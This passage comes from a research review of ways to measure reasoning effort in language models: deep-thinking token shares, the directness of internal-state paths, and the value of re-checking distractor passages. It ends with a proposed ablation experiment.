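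The researchers calculated the share of deep-thinking tokens in each response, sorted the responses into five groups by that share, and correlated the share with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over eight model settings and four mathematics and science benchmarks. The average correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy was −0.594, so longer responses were usually less accurate.

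The new measure's advantage over length is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Preferring shorter responses reverses the sign of length's correlation, to +0.594, and gave a higher correlation than the new measure in 12 of the 32 combinations. Length was positively correlated with accuracy in only three combinations, all with gpt-oss-120b at low effort. The extra tokens may have been needed in those cases because the low-effort setting kept the chains short.

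Each correlation is also calculated from five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual responses. The measure is sensitive to the threshold too. The paper compares thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 on only one model and benchmark, where 0.25 gave a weaker relationship.

The measure gives a more puzzling result when it is used to choose between attempts. The researchers sampled 48 responses per problem, kept the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, the vote was right 94.7% of the time when they calculated the share from only the first 50 tokens, and 94.0% when they used the whole response. A model can do little of the work on a competition problem in 50 tokens, so the measure may detect a promising start rather than how much effort the model goes on to make.

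A high share of deep-thinking tokens would show that the model was calculating, but not that the problem needed the calculation. The "60" in "6 × 10 = 60" could settle as late as the "48" in "4 × 12 = 48", even if the problem needs only one of these products.

### Paths through the model's internal states

Instead of looking at one token at a time, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the model's internal state over a whole chain. The state at each token is a vector, so a chain traces a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. They measured the path's directness,

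D = distance from start to end / total length of the path,

which is 1 for a straight line and close to 0 for a path that wanders or returns to where it began.

Longer paths tend to be less direct for mathematical reasons. After N equal steps in random directions, the end is typically about √N steps from the start, so directness (that distance divided by the path's length) is about 1/√N. It falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.01 after 10,000, even though the process hasn't changed.

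The study compared six reasoning models with versions without reasoning training, on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic. It estimated difficulty from how often 32 models solved each problem. To correct for length, it predicted each path's directness from the logarithm of the token count and kept only the difference between actual and predicted directness.

On Codeforces programming problems, this correction changed the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. Their paths on harder problems were therefore more direct than expected for their length. In the models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was −0.04.

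| Problems | Reasoning models | Without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The programming result suggests that reasoning models don't just run the same process for longer on harder problems. The difference remained when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect responses separately, and it was already visible in the first tenth of the chain. In mathematics, the correlation for reasoning models was close to zero. In logic, the correlation was about the same for both kinds of model, so reasoning training can't explain it.

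The size of the programming effect also varied with the method of correcting for length. Harder problems get longer chains, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate. The result is an association, and a direct path doesn't necessarily mean more effort or better reasoning. But the approach could test whether a distractor that lengthens a chain also changes the path as a harder problem would.

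### Checking a passage and returning to it

A model has to process a distractor to determine that it is irrelevant, so some of the tokens it spends on one may be justified. A careful solver would also check a passage that could matter, even if the check turned out not to change the answer.

Chen, Wu and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1. A geometry problem stated that part of a triangle had an area of 288, but the coordinates in the code for the diagram gave the whole triangle an area of 81. The model worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again without them. This was real effort, even though it led the model to ignore part of the prompt.

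Returning to a passage after ruling it out is harder to justify. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an extra passage matters, and that a check recognises 95% of the passages that matter and never mistakes an irrelevant one for relevant. If the check finds that the passage is irrelevant, the chance that it matters after all is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) = 1.2%.

A second check is therefore far less useful than the first. It could still help if the model has found something new, such as a contradiction. But in Gema and colleagues' counting test, Claude Opus 4 kept returning to the percentages after it had reached the correct answer, even though it had no such reason to do so.

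### Applying these measures to distractors

None of these studies measured how much the passages about a distractor contribute to the answer. In its closest test, *Reasoning Shift* continued the same chains with and without Shakespeare in the prompt, but it didn't change the chains. Bae and colleagues' test with pictures showed that details about the distractor were harmful overall, but it didn't separate the first check of the distractor from later returns to it.

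An experiment could do this with gpt-oss-120b and GPQA-Diamond, which several of these studies used. It would need two versions of each added passage, one irrelevant and one that changes the answer. In the pencil problem, the second version could say that Lena then gives Mara half of her remaining pencils. Mara would have 39 + 23 = 62, and a model that ignored Lena would be wrong.

1. The researchers sample many chains for each version and mark where the model first examines the added passage, where it rules the passage out and where it returns to it.
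2. They force an answer before and after each of these parts and record the change in the probability of the correct answer.
3. They remove one part at a time and let the model continue. For comparison, they replace the same part with neutral text of equal length, because the maze results suggest that even irrelevant tokens can help.
4. They measure the share of deep-thinking tokens in each part, to see whether the model is still calculating when it returns to the passage or only repeating itself.

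If the first check is real effort, removing it should lower accuracy when the passage matters and make little difference when it doesn't. If later returns to the passage are wasted, removing them should make little difference in either case, or raise accuracy where they lead the model away from a correct answer. If removing them lowers accuracy when the passage matters, the model's first checks must be unreliable, and at least some of the tokens used to return to the passage would be useful.
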